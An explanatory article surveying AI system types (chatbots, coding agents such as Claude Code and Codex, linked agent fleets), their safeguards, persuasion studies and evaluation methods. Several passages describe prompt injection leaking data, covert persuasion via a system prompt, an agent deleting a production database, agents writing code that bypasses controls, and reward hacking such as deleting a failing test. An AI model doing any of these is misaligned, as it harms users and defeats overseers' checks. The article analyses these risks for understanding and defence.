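# Kinds of AI system: chatbots, agents that run code, and fleets of linked agents

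## What an AI system consists of and how systems differ

An artificial intelligence (AI) system such as ChatGPT or Claude is built around an AI model, a trained network that turns input text or images into output. Because the model only produces output, other software has to pass it a person's question, carry out any action specified in its output and keep track of what has happened so far. The AI system consists of the model, this software, and the tools, permissions and other models used with them.

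The same model can be used in very different systems. In a chatbot, it only answers a person's messages. With access to a computer, it can edit files and run programs over many steps, and developers call this an AI agent. Some companies run fleets of thousands of agents at once, and some agents exchange messages with other companies' agents.

Researchers usually test one such arrangement at a time, and their findings may not apply to others. For example, a test showing that a model gives sound advice about databases doesn't show what an agent built on the same model will do once it has a database password.

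### The parts, from the inside out

Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, describes the model as taking in text and producing text, keeping no memory between calls, and stopping after it answers one prompt. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because its software resends the earlier messages to the model with every new one.

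The harness is the software around the model that runs it repeatedly, gives it tools and returns the results. A tool is a function that the harness can carry out, such as searching the web, running a command or querying a database. For example, suppose an answer depends on how many rows a customer table has. The model cannot access the table directly, so it writes a request in a fixed format that names the tool and the query. The harness runs the query and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. Developers call this exchange a tool call. Because the request passes through ordinary software before anything happens, a developer can have the harness block it or hold it until a person approves.

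Writers on the subject disagree about where the harness ends. Hugging Face reserves "scaffold" for what the model works from, meaning its instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the software that makes it run. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops the distinction, because in practice the software keeps rebuilding those instructions and tool lists while the agent runs. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, also takes the broad view: an agent is a model plus a harness, and the harness is everything except the model. (Testers use the same word for the software that sets an agent its test tasks and scores the results, which is a different thing.)

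Two products built on one model can behave quite differently because their harnesses differ, so a test score applies to the combination of model and harness that was tested. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) notes that current benchmarks mostly measure model and harness together, and that the field lacks an evaluation that isolates the harness's contribution. The paper also sets four conditions for an agent harness. The harness must run a loop, let the model change an outside environment, choose what the model reads at each step according to the task, and contain at least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates. A cap on the number of tool calls meets the last condition, but a written instruction to be careful does not, because it has an effect only if the model follows it.

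Memory comes in two forms. Short-term memory is the context window, the text that the model can take in at one time. It holds the instructions, the conversation and the results of tool calls. When it fills up in Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, the harness clears older tool results and summarises the rest. The product's *Glossary* warns that instructions given only in conversation may be lost in the process. A user who types "leave the archive table alone" at the start of a long session therefore cannot count on that sentence still being there at the end. Long-term memory consists of files stored outside the model. Claude Code reloads a project's main instruction file from disk after each summary, so the sentence would survive if the user put it in that file.

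A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to limit what an agent's code can reach. Claude Code's sandbox uses the operating system to restrict which files and network addresses a command can access, and the agent can work inside it without asking permission for every command. Anthropic treats this as a separate layer from its permission rules, which allow a particular tool call, deny it, or refer it to the user for a decision. A sandbox protects only what the agent can't reach from inside it, so if it allows a connection to a live database, the agent can still delete everything in that database.

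The last part, the link, exists only when a system has more than one agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines a link as any channel through which one agent affects another. A link can be a direct message or a file that two agents both read and write. The second kind is easy to create by accident. As of mid-2026, Reid and colleagues had found no company, among those they talked with, that deliberately connected different agents across several business functions, but they note that different employees' assistants may already be linked through shared documents, calendars and code.

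### The loop that makes a system an agent

Reid and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for systems that work in a loop, in which they plan how to make progress, act through a tool, observe the outcome and start again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes much the same cycle as gathering context, taking action and verifying results. An agent asked to count a company's customers might plan to query a table called "customers", run the query and get an error because no such table exists. It would then list the tables, find one called "clients" and query that, choosing these steps in response to the error rather than following a script written in advance.

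Anthropic's *Building effective agents* classes a fixed chain of prompts as a workflow, in which models and tools follow predefined code paths, rather than an agent, in which the model directs its own process. One of its example workflows has a model write an outline, checks the outline against certain criteria and then has the model write the document. Macedo's example always retrieves a text, generates an answer from it and formats the answer. If it retrieves the wrong text, it still generates and formats an answer from that text. A programmer can add a check that halts the chain at that point, but that branch is also predefined.

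A tester can read a chain's possible steps before it runs, though the chain can still do harm, for example if its last step deletes files. Anthropic recommends agents for problems where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take, and warns that their errors can compound. A tester of agents instead has to examine trajectories, the full records of an agent's steps on a task, and can see only a sample of those that might occur.

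Some theorists think a loop is not enough to make a system an agent. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) argues that a system can have a model, memory, tools, planning and even feedback without being an agent in a stronger sense, which depends on how those parts work together over time. He considers most current agents largely reactive because, although they carry out long tasks well, they start only when a request or a schedule triggers them. That is a fair description of much of the market. The looser definition is more useful for questions of safety, though, because a system that acts only when triggered can still do damage once it starts.

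### A formal description

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study by researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, write an agent system as

S = (A, E, C, Ω)

A is the set of one or more agents. E is the environment they share, such as a website or a file system. C is the communication pattern, which specifies which agents can send messages to which others. Ω (omega) is the coordinating policy, which determines how the system combines the agents' outputs, whether a lead agent can overrule the others, what carries over from one round to the next and when the work ends. In a single-agent system, A has one member, C is empty and there are no other agents for Ω to coordinate.

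The loop also has a short form. At step t, an agent has a history hₜ of everything it has done and seen, beginning with the task:

αₜ = π(hₜ), oₜ = E(αₜ), hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, αₜ, oₜ)

The model supplies the decision rule π, which picks an action αₜ based on the history. The environment then returns an observation oₜ. The function f adds both to the history, trimming it if it exceeds the context window, and π uses the updated history to pick the next action. In a fixed chain, the programmer sets the sequence of actions beforehand, so observations can't change which action comes next.

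Kim and colleagues use the same idea to decide whether a task needs an agent. They take the best score that any interactive method could reach, subtract the best score possible in a single pass, and divide the difference by the interactive score. A task counts as agentic when the result exceeds a chosen threshold. For example, if interaction could reach 80% and a single pass 20%, the result is 0.75. Whether a task counts as agentic can change as models improve, because a software repair that takes many steps now may take a later model only one.

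Systems with several agents can be grouped by four patterns of communication (C). In the independent pattern, agents work separately and send their results to a collecting point. In the centralised pattern, a lead agent exchanges messages with each of its subagents. In the decentralised pattern, every agent can talk to every other. The hybrid pattern has a lead agent and a few direct channels between subagents. As systems grow, the number of channels rises much faster in the decentralised pattern than in the centralised one. A lead agent with 1,000 subagents needs 1,000 channels, while 1,000 agents that can all talk to each other need 499,500.

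C covers only explicit messages, so a shared file belongs to E. A fleet that looks independent according to C may therefore still have links, in the sense of Reid and colleagues, through whatever its members read and write in common. Anyone checking whether agents can influence one another has to look at both C and E. S also has no symbol for the people who might step in or the organisations that own the agents. Kim and colleagues built the notation to compare performance, which does not require including these people and organisations, but answering questions about harm does.

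### Four ways in which systems differ

AI systems differ in what they can change. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, notes that a chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output, for example by running malicious code it wrote, while an agent can cause harm directly. The survey counted a system as an agent only if it had write access to a computer and could choose among tools. Write access comes in degrees. An agent that can alter only a sandboxed copy of a database can do far less harm than one that can alter the live database and its backups.

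**How much a person steers it.** *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user. In its hypothetical example, an agent with the same model, tools and computer always gets the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Only the design of the interaction varies.

| Level | Role of the user | Who does what | How the user can intervene |
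|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page | Controls the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user might analyse data while the agent reads reports | Edits the plan and can take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works for long stretches, and asks for preferences and expertise | Comments, pauses the agent, requests changes |
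| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it cannot go on, or before consequential actions | Says yes or no, supplies passwords |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Reads the activity log; has an emergency off-switch |

The names in Feng and colleagues' scale describe the person, which can mislead because another scale uses "consultant" and "collaborator" for the AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, lists both scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, uses Feng and colleagues' version unchanged.

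Feng and colleagues' main claim is that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its ability. Claude Code supports this, since a user can switch between approval settings with a keystroke while the model stays the same. In one setting, a second model reviews most actions in place of the person. Anthropic makes this the default for interactive terminal sessions on several of its plans. The "approver" may therefore be software, which Feng and colleagues allow for by counting an AI that issues a request as a user. Their proposed test of autonomy fits the claim less well. It measures the least human help an agent needs to reach a set score, and a more capable agent will need less help regardless of how its developer meant it to behave.

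The levels also overstate some differences in risk. Requiring a click before an agent acts makes it safer only if the person thinks before clicking, and Feng and colleagues themselves worry about disengaged users who approve whatever appears.

Systems differ in how many agents they have and how those agents are linked. Even without links, a thousand agents can all make the same mistake, because they run on the same model with the same instructions. When agents are linked, one agent's mistake can also become another's input. Reid and colleagues argue that linked systems show behaviour that can't be fully predicted from any individual agent's design, so they consider testing each agent alone insufficient.

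**How many organisations govern them.** A company has full control over a link between two of its own agents. It can govern a link to a supplier's agent only through a contract or the terms of a shared platform, and a link to an unknown agent on the open web may not be covered by any agreement. Reid and colleagues derive three levels of shared governance from these differences. Even a single agent can answer to two parties. Ferreira distinguishes the principal, on whose behalf an agent acts, from the owner, who keeps it running. When a vendor runs an agent for a customer, the customer can withdraw the agent's authority to act but may have to rely on the vendor to switch it off.

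### Why the four do not form one ladder

How autonomous an AI system is and how much it can do vary separately, so systems don't form a simple progression from the harmless chatbot to the dangerous fleet. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs in the background all day without supervision and has only a calculator as a tool. It is highly autonomous by their scale, but it can change almost nothing. Another agent, which has many tools and asks its user for feedback before continuing, is less autonomous even though it can do far more.

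The number of agents is also a poor guide to how much harm a system can do. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, teams of agents exchanged many messages as they planned how to craft objects in an environment based on the video game Minecraft, and the worst possible outcome was a failed recipe. By contrast, a single coding agent with the power to delete data caused a 30-hour outage at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database with one command, according to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The cloud provider's system erased the backups along with it.

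*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) likewise grades agents on several separate scales, including the complexity of their goals and the range of tasks they can handle. Separate scales can still affect one another. If each of 1,000 agents asks for approval once an hour, a request arrives every 3.6 seconds on average, and the approver has in effect become an observer. A thousand agents will therefore be under less human control than the developer measured with one, even if every setting stays the same.

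### One request, five systems

Suppose a shop's database lists many customers twice, and an employee types "remove the duplicate customer records". If a father and son in the database share a name and an address, a simple matching rule will mistake them for one customer.

A **chatbot** returns text, probably a few lines of database code that delete any record whose name and address match an earlier one. This does not change the database. The son's record is deleted only if the employee runs the code, so the employee can prevent the mistake by reading the code closely or trying it on a copy of the database first.

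A **code-running agent** with access to the database inspects the table, writes similar code, runs it and reports that it removed, say, 412 duplicates, including the son's record. Its final check finds no remaining matches because it uses the same faulty rule as the deletion. An employee acting as approver could have stopped the command before it ran, while an observer would have seen it in the log afterwards. Whoever set up the access could have prevented the loss by giving the agent a copy to work on. To recover the deleted records, the shop would need a backup stored where the agent cannot delete it. Claude Code saves restore points for the files it edits, but Anthropic notes that these do not track changes made through shell commands, a common way for an agent to reach a database.

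Using a **lead agent and subagents** speeds up the work but makes a new kind of error possible. The lead agent assigns the northern branch's customers to one subagent and the southern branch's to another, and tells both to search the whole table for matches. A woman who shops at both branches has two records. The first subagent deletes the northern one because it has a match in the south, and the second deletes the southern one because it has a match in the north. Both followed their instructions, but the woman now has no record. The subagents exchanged no messages and affected each other only through the shared table. The employee receives a summary of the subagents' summaries, with a plausible total. The employee could have interrupted the session, but would have had to read both trajectories side by side to notice the problem. The developer could more easily have prevented it by letting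 the subagents only propose deletions and having the lead agent compare the lists.

If the shop is instead a large retailer, it might use a **linked fleet** of several thousand agents to clean up billing, deliveries, the loyalty scheme and old support tickets at once. One agent writes in a shared file that the same name and address mean the same person, and the others read the file and apply the rule. The employee sees a progress figure rise on a dashboard. Meanwhile, the agents are merging the records of fathers and sons in every system the company has, and most of the trajectories show an agent correctly applying a rule it found in the file. The retailer has the authority to stop the agents because it owns all of them and the links between them. But nobody can read thousands of trajectories as they unfold, so whether the retailer can stop the agents in time depends on what it built beforehand,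 such as a limit on deletions per hour or a switch that halts the whole fleet.

Finally, the shop's agent asks the **agent of another company**, a delivery firm, to remove the same duplicates from its address book. The delivery firm's agent reports that the work is complete, but the shop cannot check this. Records have now changed at both companies, and a parcel on its way to the son may have lost its address. The shop could have stopped its own agent before it sent the request. Once the request is sent, only the delivery firm can halt the deletions or restore the records, and only a contract obliges it to. If a vendor runs the delivery firm's agent, the firm can withdraw the agent's authority to act, but it may have to ask the vendor to switch the agent off.

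## ChatGPT: from a text-only chatbot to a chat window with tools

OpenAI, an American AI company, released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a text-only chatbot. The company has since connected it to the web, to users' email and files, and to computers where it can work unattended. Users can still access most of these features by typing into a chat window.

### One turn of a plain chatbot

Suppose a tenant types "write to my landlord about the broken boiler". The chatbot's software assembles one long text for the model. It contains the developer's instructions (the system prompt), any standing instructions the user has saved, the conversation so far and the new message. The model then writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each token depends on everything before it. If s stands for all the instructions, m for the user's messages and r for the replies,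 the model draws its reply at turn t from a probability distribution:

rₜ ~ p(· | s, m₁, r₁, …, mₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, mₜ)

Because the model samples its reply, the same question can get different answers. The system prompt s is part of every turn, so whoever writes it can alter every reply without the user seeing the change.

The turn ends when the reply is complete, and the letter stays on the tenant's screen until the tenant copies it into an email and sends it.

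### What each addition let ChatGPT read or change

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company's running list of changes. Many features reached paying users first.

| Date | Addition | What the system could newly read or change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Launch | Read the conversation; changed nothing outside it |
| May 2023 | Web browsing and plugins | Read current web pages; use other companies' services |
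| July 2023 | Code interpreter | Run code and work on uploaded files |
| February 2024 | Memory | Carry details from one conversation into later ones |
| January 2025 | Scheduled tasks | Start work at a set time, without a new message |
| May to August 2025 | Connectors | Read the user's stored files, email and calendar |
| September 2025 | Instant Checkout | Place an order with a shop once the user confirms it |
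| March to June 2026 | More actions in connected apps | Change content in some apps; send email from the chat |
| July 2026 | ChatGPT Work | Carry out long tasks across apps, files and websites |
| August 2026 | Website sign-in and event triggers | Act inside the user's web accounts; start when an email arrives |
| September 2026 | Dots | Keep working between conversations on a cloud computer |
| November 2026 | ChatGPT Wallet | Pay for purchases that the user approves |

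A web page or email that ChatGPT reads becomes part of the model's input, along with the user's message, so an outsider can plant text there to steer the model. This attack, called prompt injection, could for example lead the system to send private data to a stranger. In June 2026 OpenAI gave all logged-in users the option to turn on Lockdown Mode, which reduces this risk by restricting live browsing, agent mode and other features that use the network.

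The tenant now has much less to do to send the letter. Since June 2026, a subscriber with a connected Gmail account can have ChatGPT draft the letter and send it without leaving the chat. Since August, the landlord's reply can also trigger a task, so ChatGPT can draft a response while the tenant is asleep. ChatGPT still waits for the tenant to approve some actions, depending on a setting. Users can have it ask every time it uses a connected app, before any change, or only before important changes. When OpenAI loosened the default for new connections to health data in September 2026, it noted that more than 70% of users of that feature already let ChatGPT use the data without asking each time. Most of them had thus given permission once, in advance, instead of deciding what to do after every answer as they would with a plain chatbot.

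Dots, always-on agents with their own cloud computers, go furthest. A subscriber gives a dot a goal, access to apps and limits on what it may do alone. According to OpenAI's general *Release notes* (2026), a dot can now also shop. Before it pays, the user reviews the merchant, the items and the total, and authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The dot receives a substitute for the card number, so it can't leak the real one.

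### One name, several systems

By late 2026 the ChatGPT desktop app offered Chat for questions, Work for longer tasks and Codex for writing software, and some subscribers also had dots. Companies could also build workspace agents, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) describe as able to handle entire workflows.

Even within the Chat tab, users can be running different kinds of system. In October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Pro, an option in that tab, so that several agents can work on parts of a task in parallel, which makes it a multi-agent system. Users on the free plan can also open a temporary chat, which by default uses no memory, custom instructions or plugins and is therefore close to the 2022 chatbot with a newer model.

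A setting can also change while its name stays the same. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's reasoning time on its lighter settings and, by mistake, on the "Extended" setting too. It restored Extended on 4 February. A test of GPT-5.2 on Extended in December might not have held for users in January, even if the tester had recorded the product, model and setting correctly.

The statement "ChatGPT was tested" is therefore incomplete. To tell which users a result applies to, readers need to know the test date, the model, the mode, the reasoning setting, and what memory, apps and permissions the system had.

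### Grading answers one at a time

Testers usually examine a chat-only system by sending it a fixed list of prompts, recording each answer and grading it. The grade can come from an answer key, a person or another model, and the score is often the share of answers that pass. This method takes few resources, and anyone can repeat it on the next model.

Testing a model once per question doesn't show how much its answers vary between attempts. So for its o3-pro model in June 2025, OpenAI reported a stricter measure that counts a question as solved only if the model gets it right in all four attempts. If a model answers each question correctly 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, it would solve about 66% of questions (0.9⁴) by this measure.

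The method also assumes that the prompts resemble what people really send, that the instructions and tools match those users have, that one answer can stand in for a long conversation, and that a grader can see the harm by reading the text. Repeating the prompt doesn't help with any of these assumptions. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, and said it had become better at guiding conversations. Four days later the company withdrew the update because the replies were too agreeable. A single flattering answer can look harmless to a grader, but a person who gets one after another may come to rely on them.

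Persuasion is even harder to grade this way, because the harm is a change in the reader. *This House Debates AI* notes that most evidence on persuasive AI comes from single-turn exchanges or comparisons with weak human opponents. The study tested Meta's Llama 3.1 in 100 six-turn debates against 20 experienced debaters, and independent raters judged that the model won 51.2% of them.

To learn whether text changes minds, researchers have to question people before and after they read it, or compare them with people who read something else. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a move from benchmarks to experiments of this kind. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports one of the larger experiments, which tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models persuaded people more than standard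 campaign advertisements did, but their persuasiveness clearly varied, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

### What text alone can do

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing how well AI and skilled people persuade others, based on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

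| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, were paid for an average of eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

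The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote and how fast. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues used prompts and added delays to hold the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. They didn't retrain any model, so persuasion scores, too, depend on more than the model.

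The same limit cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims correlated closely with how much people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. In a plain chatbot, the reader is the last safeguard against false claims, but these participants hardly noticed them. The correlation between the share of a partner's claims that were false and participants' feeling that the partner had made things up was only 0.05.

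In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI needed no payment tool, since the participants made the donations themselves. But five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any effect on a new decision to donate.

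These participants were doing paid research tasks, and the typical policy conversation took 14 minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search, file uploads and voice, and had American voters use it for four weeks. Then they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight more weeks. The first group kept the ordinary chatbot. For the second, the researchers changed the system prompt so that the chatbot would argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening. The third group kept the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

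Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These shifts are equivalent to changes of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The effect of the covert argument was too small to distinguish from zero.

One reason is that basic income seldom came up, although Velez and colleagues paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned it to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the subject.

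Limited reach explains only part of the gap. The covert instruction raised the share of people who met the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points, and Velez and colleagues estimate the effect on those people at 0.068 standard deviations:

0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.035

If the people who weren't reached had responded like those who were, reaching everyone would have doubled the average effect, to about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The rest of the gap is probably because a passing mention has only a weak effect. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

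Together the two studies suggest that text alone can shift opinions and money when a person has a long, fact-heavy conversation, the kind a campaign or fundraiser would set up a chatbot to hold. A company that slipped a political instruction into a general assistant would have far less effect. It would also risk losing users, because people in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues caution that they changed only the prompt, that training a model to persuade could do more, and that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

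They also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outside auditors could catch it by sending the same prompts over time and comparing the answers. This is harder when memory is switched on. The covert instruction in the experiment depended on each user's earlier opinion, so an auditor with a blank account might never trigger it.

Reach also depends on the kind of system. In the experiment, participants chose the topics, so the chatbot had to wait for an opening. Since October 2026, a dot has been able to text its owner first, so one with a covert instruction wouldn't have to wait. But an assistant that kept bringing up politics would be easy to notice.

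## Claude Code and Codex: agents that write and run code

Claude Code, made by Anthropic, and Codex, made by OpenAI, are agents that write and repair software. A programmer describes a job in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project's files, changes them and runs programs to see whether the changes worked. Agents became good at this work earlier than at most other kinds. Reid and colleagues attribute this to fast, automatic feedback. A program can check code and reveal errors quickly, which helps developers train models. Legal work, by contrast, needs a qualified person to assess it.

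### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but charges for delivery on orders of exactly £50. A programmer asks a coding agent to fix this. The shop's code has 140 automated tests, short programs that each run a piece of the code and check that the result is correct.

1. The agent searches the project for "delivery" and opens the file that works out the charge. One line makes delivery free if the total is greater than 50.
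2. It runs the 140 tests. They all pass, because none of them checks that delivery is free on an order of exactly £50.
3. It writes a new test for a £50 order and runs it. The test fails, which confirms the bug.
4. It changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to".
5. It reruns everything. The new test passes, but an older one now fails. That test checks only that the checkout and the invoice agree on a £50 order, and the invoice program has its own copy of the delivery rule, which still charges for delivery.
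6. It corrects the copy and runs the tests again. All 141 pass.
7. It reports which two files it changed and which test it added.

The agent found the second copy of the rule only because it ran the tests. A chatbot that saw only the first file would probably have suggested the same one-line correction, and the shop's invoices would have been wrong.

At step 5 the agent could also have removed the failure by deleting the older test. The remaining 140 tests would have passed, and the report might have looked much the same. But customers would have received invoices charging them for delivery that was free at checkout.

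### Tools that nobody supplied

An agent with a fixed set of tools can surprise its owner only in how it combines them. Five tools used over ten steps allow nearly ten million sequences (5¹⁰), but every sequence draws on the same five actions, and the owner can rule out an action by removing its tool.

A coding agent needs a tool that runs whatever program the model writes, so its owner can't list its possible actions in this way. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, March 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes its own function for sending email and so bypasses the email tool that its company controls. Such an agent can also change its own instructions or create tools that remain after the task ends. The paper calls this an emerging concern because most agents that companies used at the time could not run code without restrictions.

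Running code also changes what a person's approval covers. Suppose the programmer in the delivery example has to approve each command. "Run the tests" looks the same at steps 2 and 3, but at step 3 it also runs a test the agent has just written. A test is a program, so it could delete files as easily as check a price. The programmer would have to read the new test first to know what they are approving.

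### Containers, network limits and approval prompts

Safeguards inside an agent's own software give limited protection. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent that can write code can in principle write code that gets round them. Developers therefore put some limits outside the agent. One method is to run it in a container, a closed-off environment where programs can use only the files and connections they are given. When OpenAI launched Codex as a cloud service in May 2025, each task ran in its own container with internet access turned off. OpenAI let users turn it on a month later. Claude Code can work inside its sandbox on the programmer's own machine.

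Network limits prevent some work. For example, an agent without a connection can't download a missing software package that a repair needs. If the owner allows downloads, the agent is exposed to prompt injection. Allowing only a few named addresses reduces the risk, though data can still leave through any of them that accepts uploads.

The harness can also pause for a person's approval before an action. Kaptein and colleagues value this but, like Feng and colleagues, worry about people who approve without thinking. They add that by the time the harness pauses, the agent's earlier steps may already have broken a rule.

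They propose judging each step in light of the steps before it. In their framework, a policy is a function that takes the agent's identity, its path so far, the action it proposes and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the action would break a rule. Reading a customer file and sending an email may each be harmless, but an email sent just after the agent has read the file may leak it. Ordinary access control usually ignores the path, so it has to permit both actions or forbid one of them altogether.

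The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Code-running agents are also a hard case for it, because one program can both read the file and send it. The policy then applies to a single step, "run this program", and enforcing it requires predicting what the program will do. A container with no outside connection would stop the leak without anyone having to understand the program.

### Grading the result and the route

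A tester can grade a chatbot's answer by reading it, but to grade a coding agent, the tester has to check the end state, meaning the files and anything else the agent changed, and the trajectory that led to it.

Testers often grade the end state by running tests that the agent hasn't seen. In the delivery example, a hidden test comparing the checkout with the invoice would catch an agent that had deleted the visible test, but not one that repaired the rule and also copied the customer database into a public folder. To catch that, the tester has to check what else changed or read the trajectory.

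Failures need the same attention as successes. If the agent had run out of tokens after step 4, it would have left the shop with a new fault, a checkout and an invoice that did not match. If the score records only "not solved", this run would get the same score as one in which the agent changed nothing.

Reward hacking means passing a check in a way that defeats its purpose. It is common enough to cast doubt on test scores, because an agent that appears to have solved a hard problem may have exploited a weakness in the test instead. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations.

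Whether an agent has cheated on a test depends on what the test is meant to represent. NIST, the American standards agency, defines one type of cheating, solution contamination, as solving a task with information that the tester did not intend the agent to have and that would not be available in the realistic setting. For example, an agent asked to fix an old bug in a public project might find the fix that the project's programmers later published. That spoils the test, because a programmer with a new bug has no published fix to find. But looking up the fix would be sensible if the agent's actual job were to bring an old copy of the project up to date.

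NIST (2025) looked for cheating by running a transcript analysis tool over its agents' records and having people confirm each successful case the tool reported. It warned that the tool might have missed others, and urged other testers to look for cheating in the same way and share what they found. Because both people and AI judges can be unreliable, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in programming tasks so that software can tell when an agent uses one. It also tests whether warnings in the prompt prevent only the shortcuts they mention or others too. The count is dependable for the planted shortcuts, but someone still has to read the agents' records to find shortcuts they invent themselves.

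### What a score depends on besides the model

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, an American nonprofit, tests AI models. Before the main test, METR's staff try a model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a suitable harness (Claude Code and Codex are among the options) and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run each main task six times with a limit on tokens and time, and afterwards check whether the agent had enough tokens.

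Without these steps, a model could fail because the harness misread its output or because the budget ran out. The procedure also means two models' scores may come from different harnesses. That is reasonable for measuring what each model can do in a good setup, but a company that runs both in the same harness might see them rank differently.

A tester could isolate the effect of the harness by changing it while keeping the model, tasks and budget fixed. As Macedo noted, the field has lacked such an evaluation. METR has some indirect evidence from January 2026, when it changed its testing infrastructure and enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes most of the resulting changes in scores to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and a relatively small share to the infrastructure. But this was one change by a tester that tunes its setups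 carefully, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a company moves a model into a harness that nobody has tuned for it.

### METR's time horizon

METR is best known for a measure that Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced to express what an agent can do in terms of human work. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the agent has an even chance of success. For most tasks, METR gets the human times by paying skilled professionals to do the work. It then fits a curve to the agent's results, which can be written as

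p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, p(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success, h is its 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p(t) is one half.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. These two figures give a b of about 0.815, which determines the rest of the curve.

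| Time a person needs | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 36% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The choice between 50% and 80% matters to anyone relying on the work. If GPT-5 takes on five separate tasks at its 80% horizon of 25 minutes and its successes are independent, it will complete all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With five tasks at its 50% horizon, the chance is about 3%. Many jobs need a success rate above 80%. Extending the curve to 99% would give a horizon of about half a minute, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more very short tasks.

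A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of a given length, and the success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again after a failure would therefore help with some tasks but not others.

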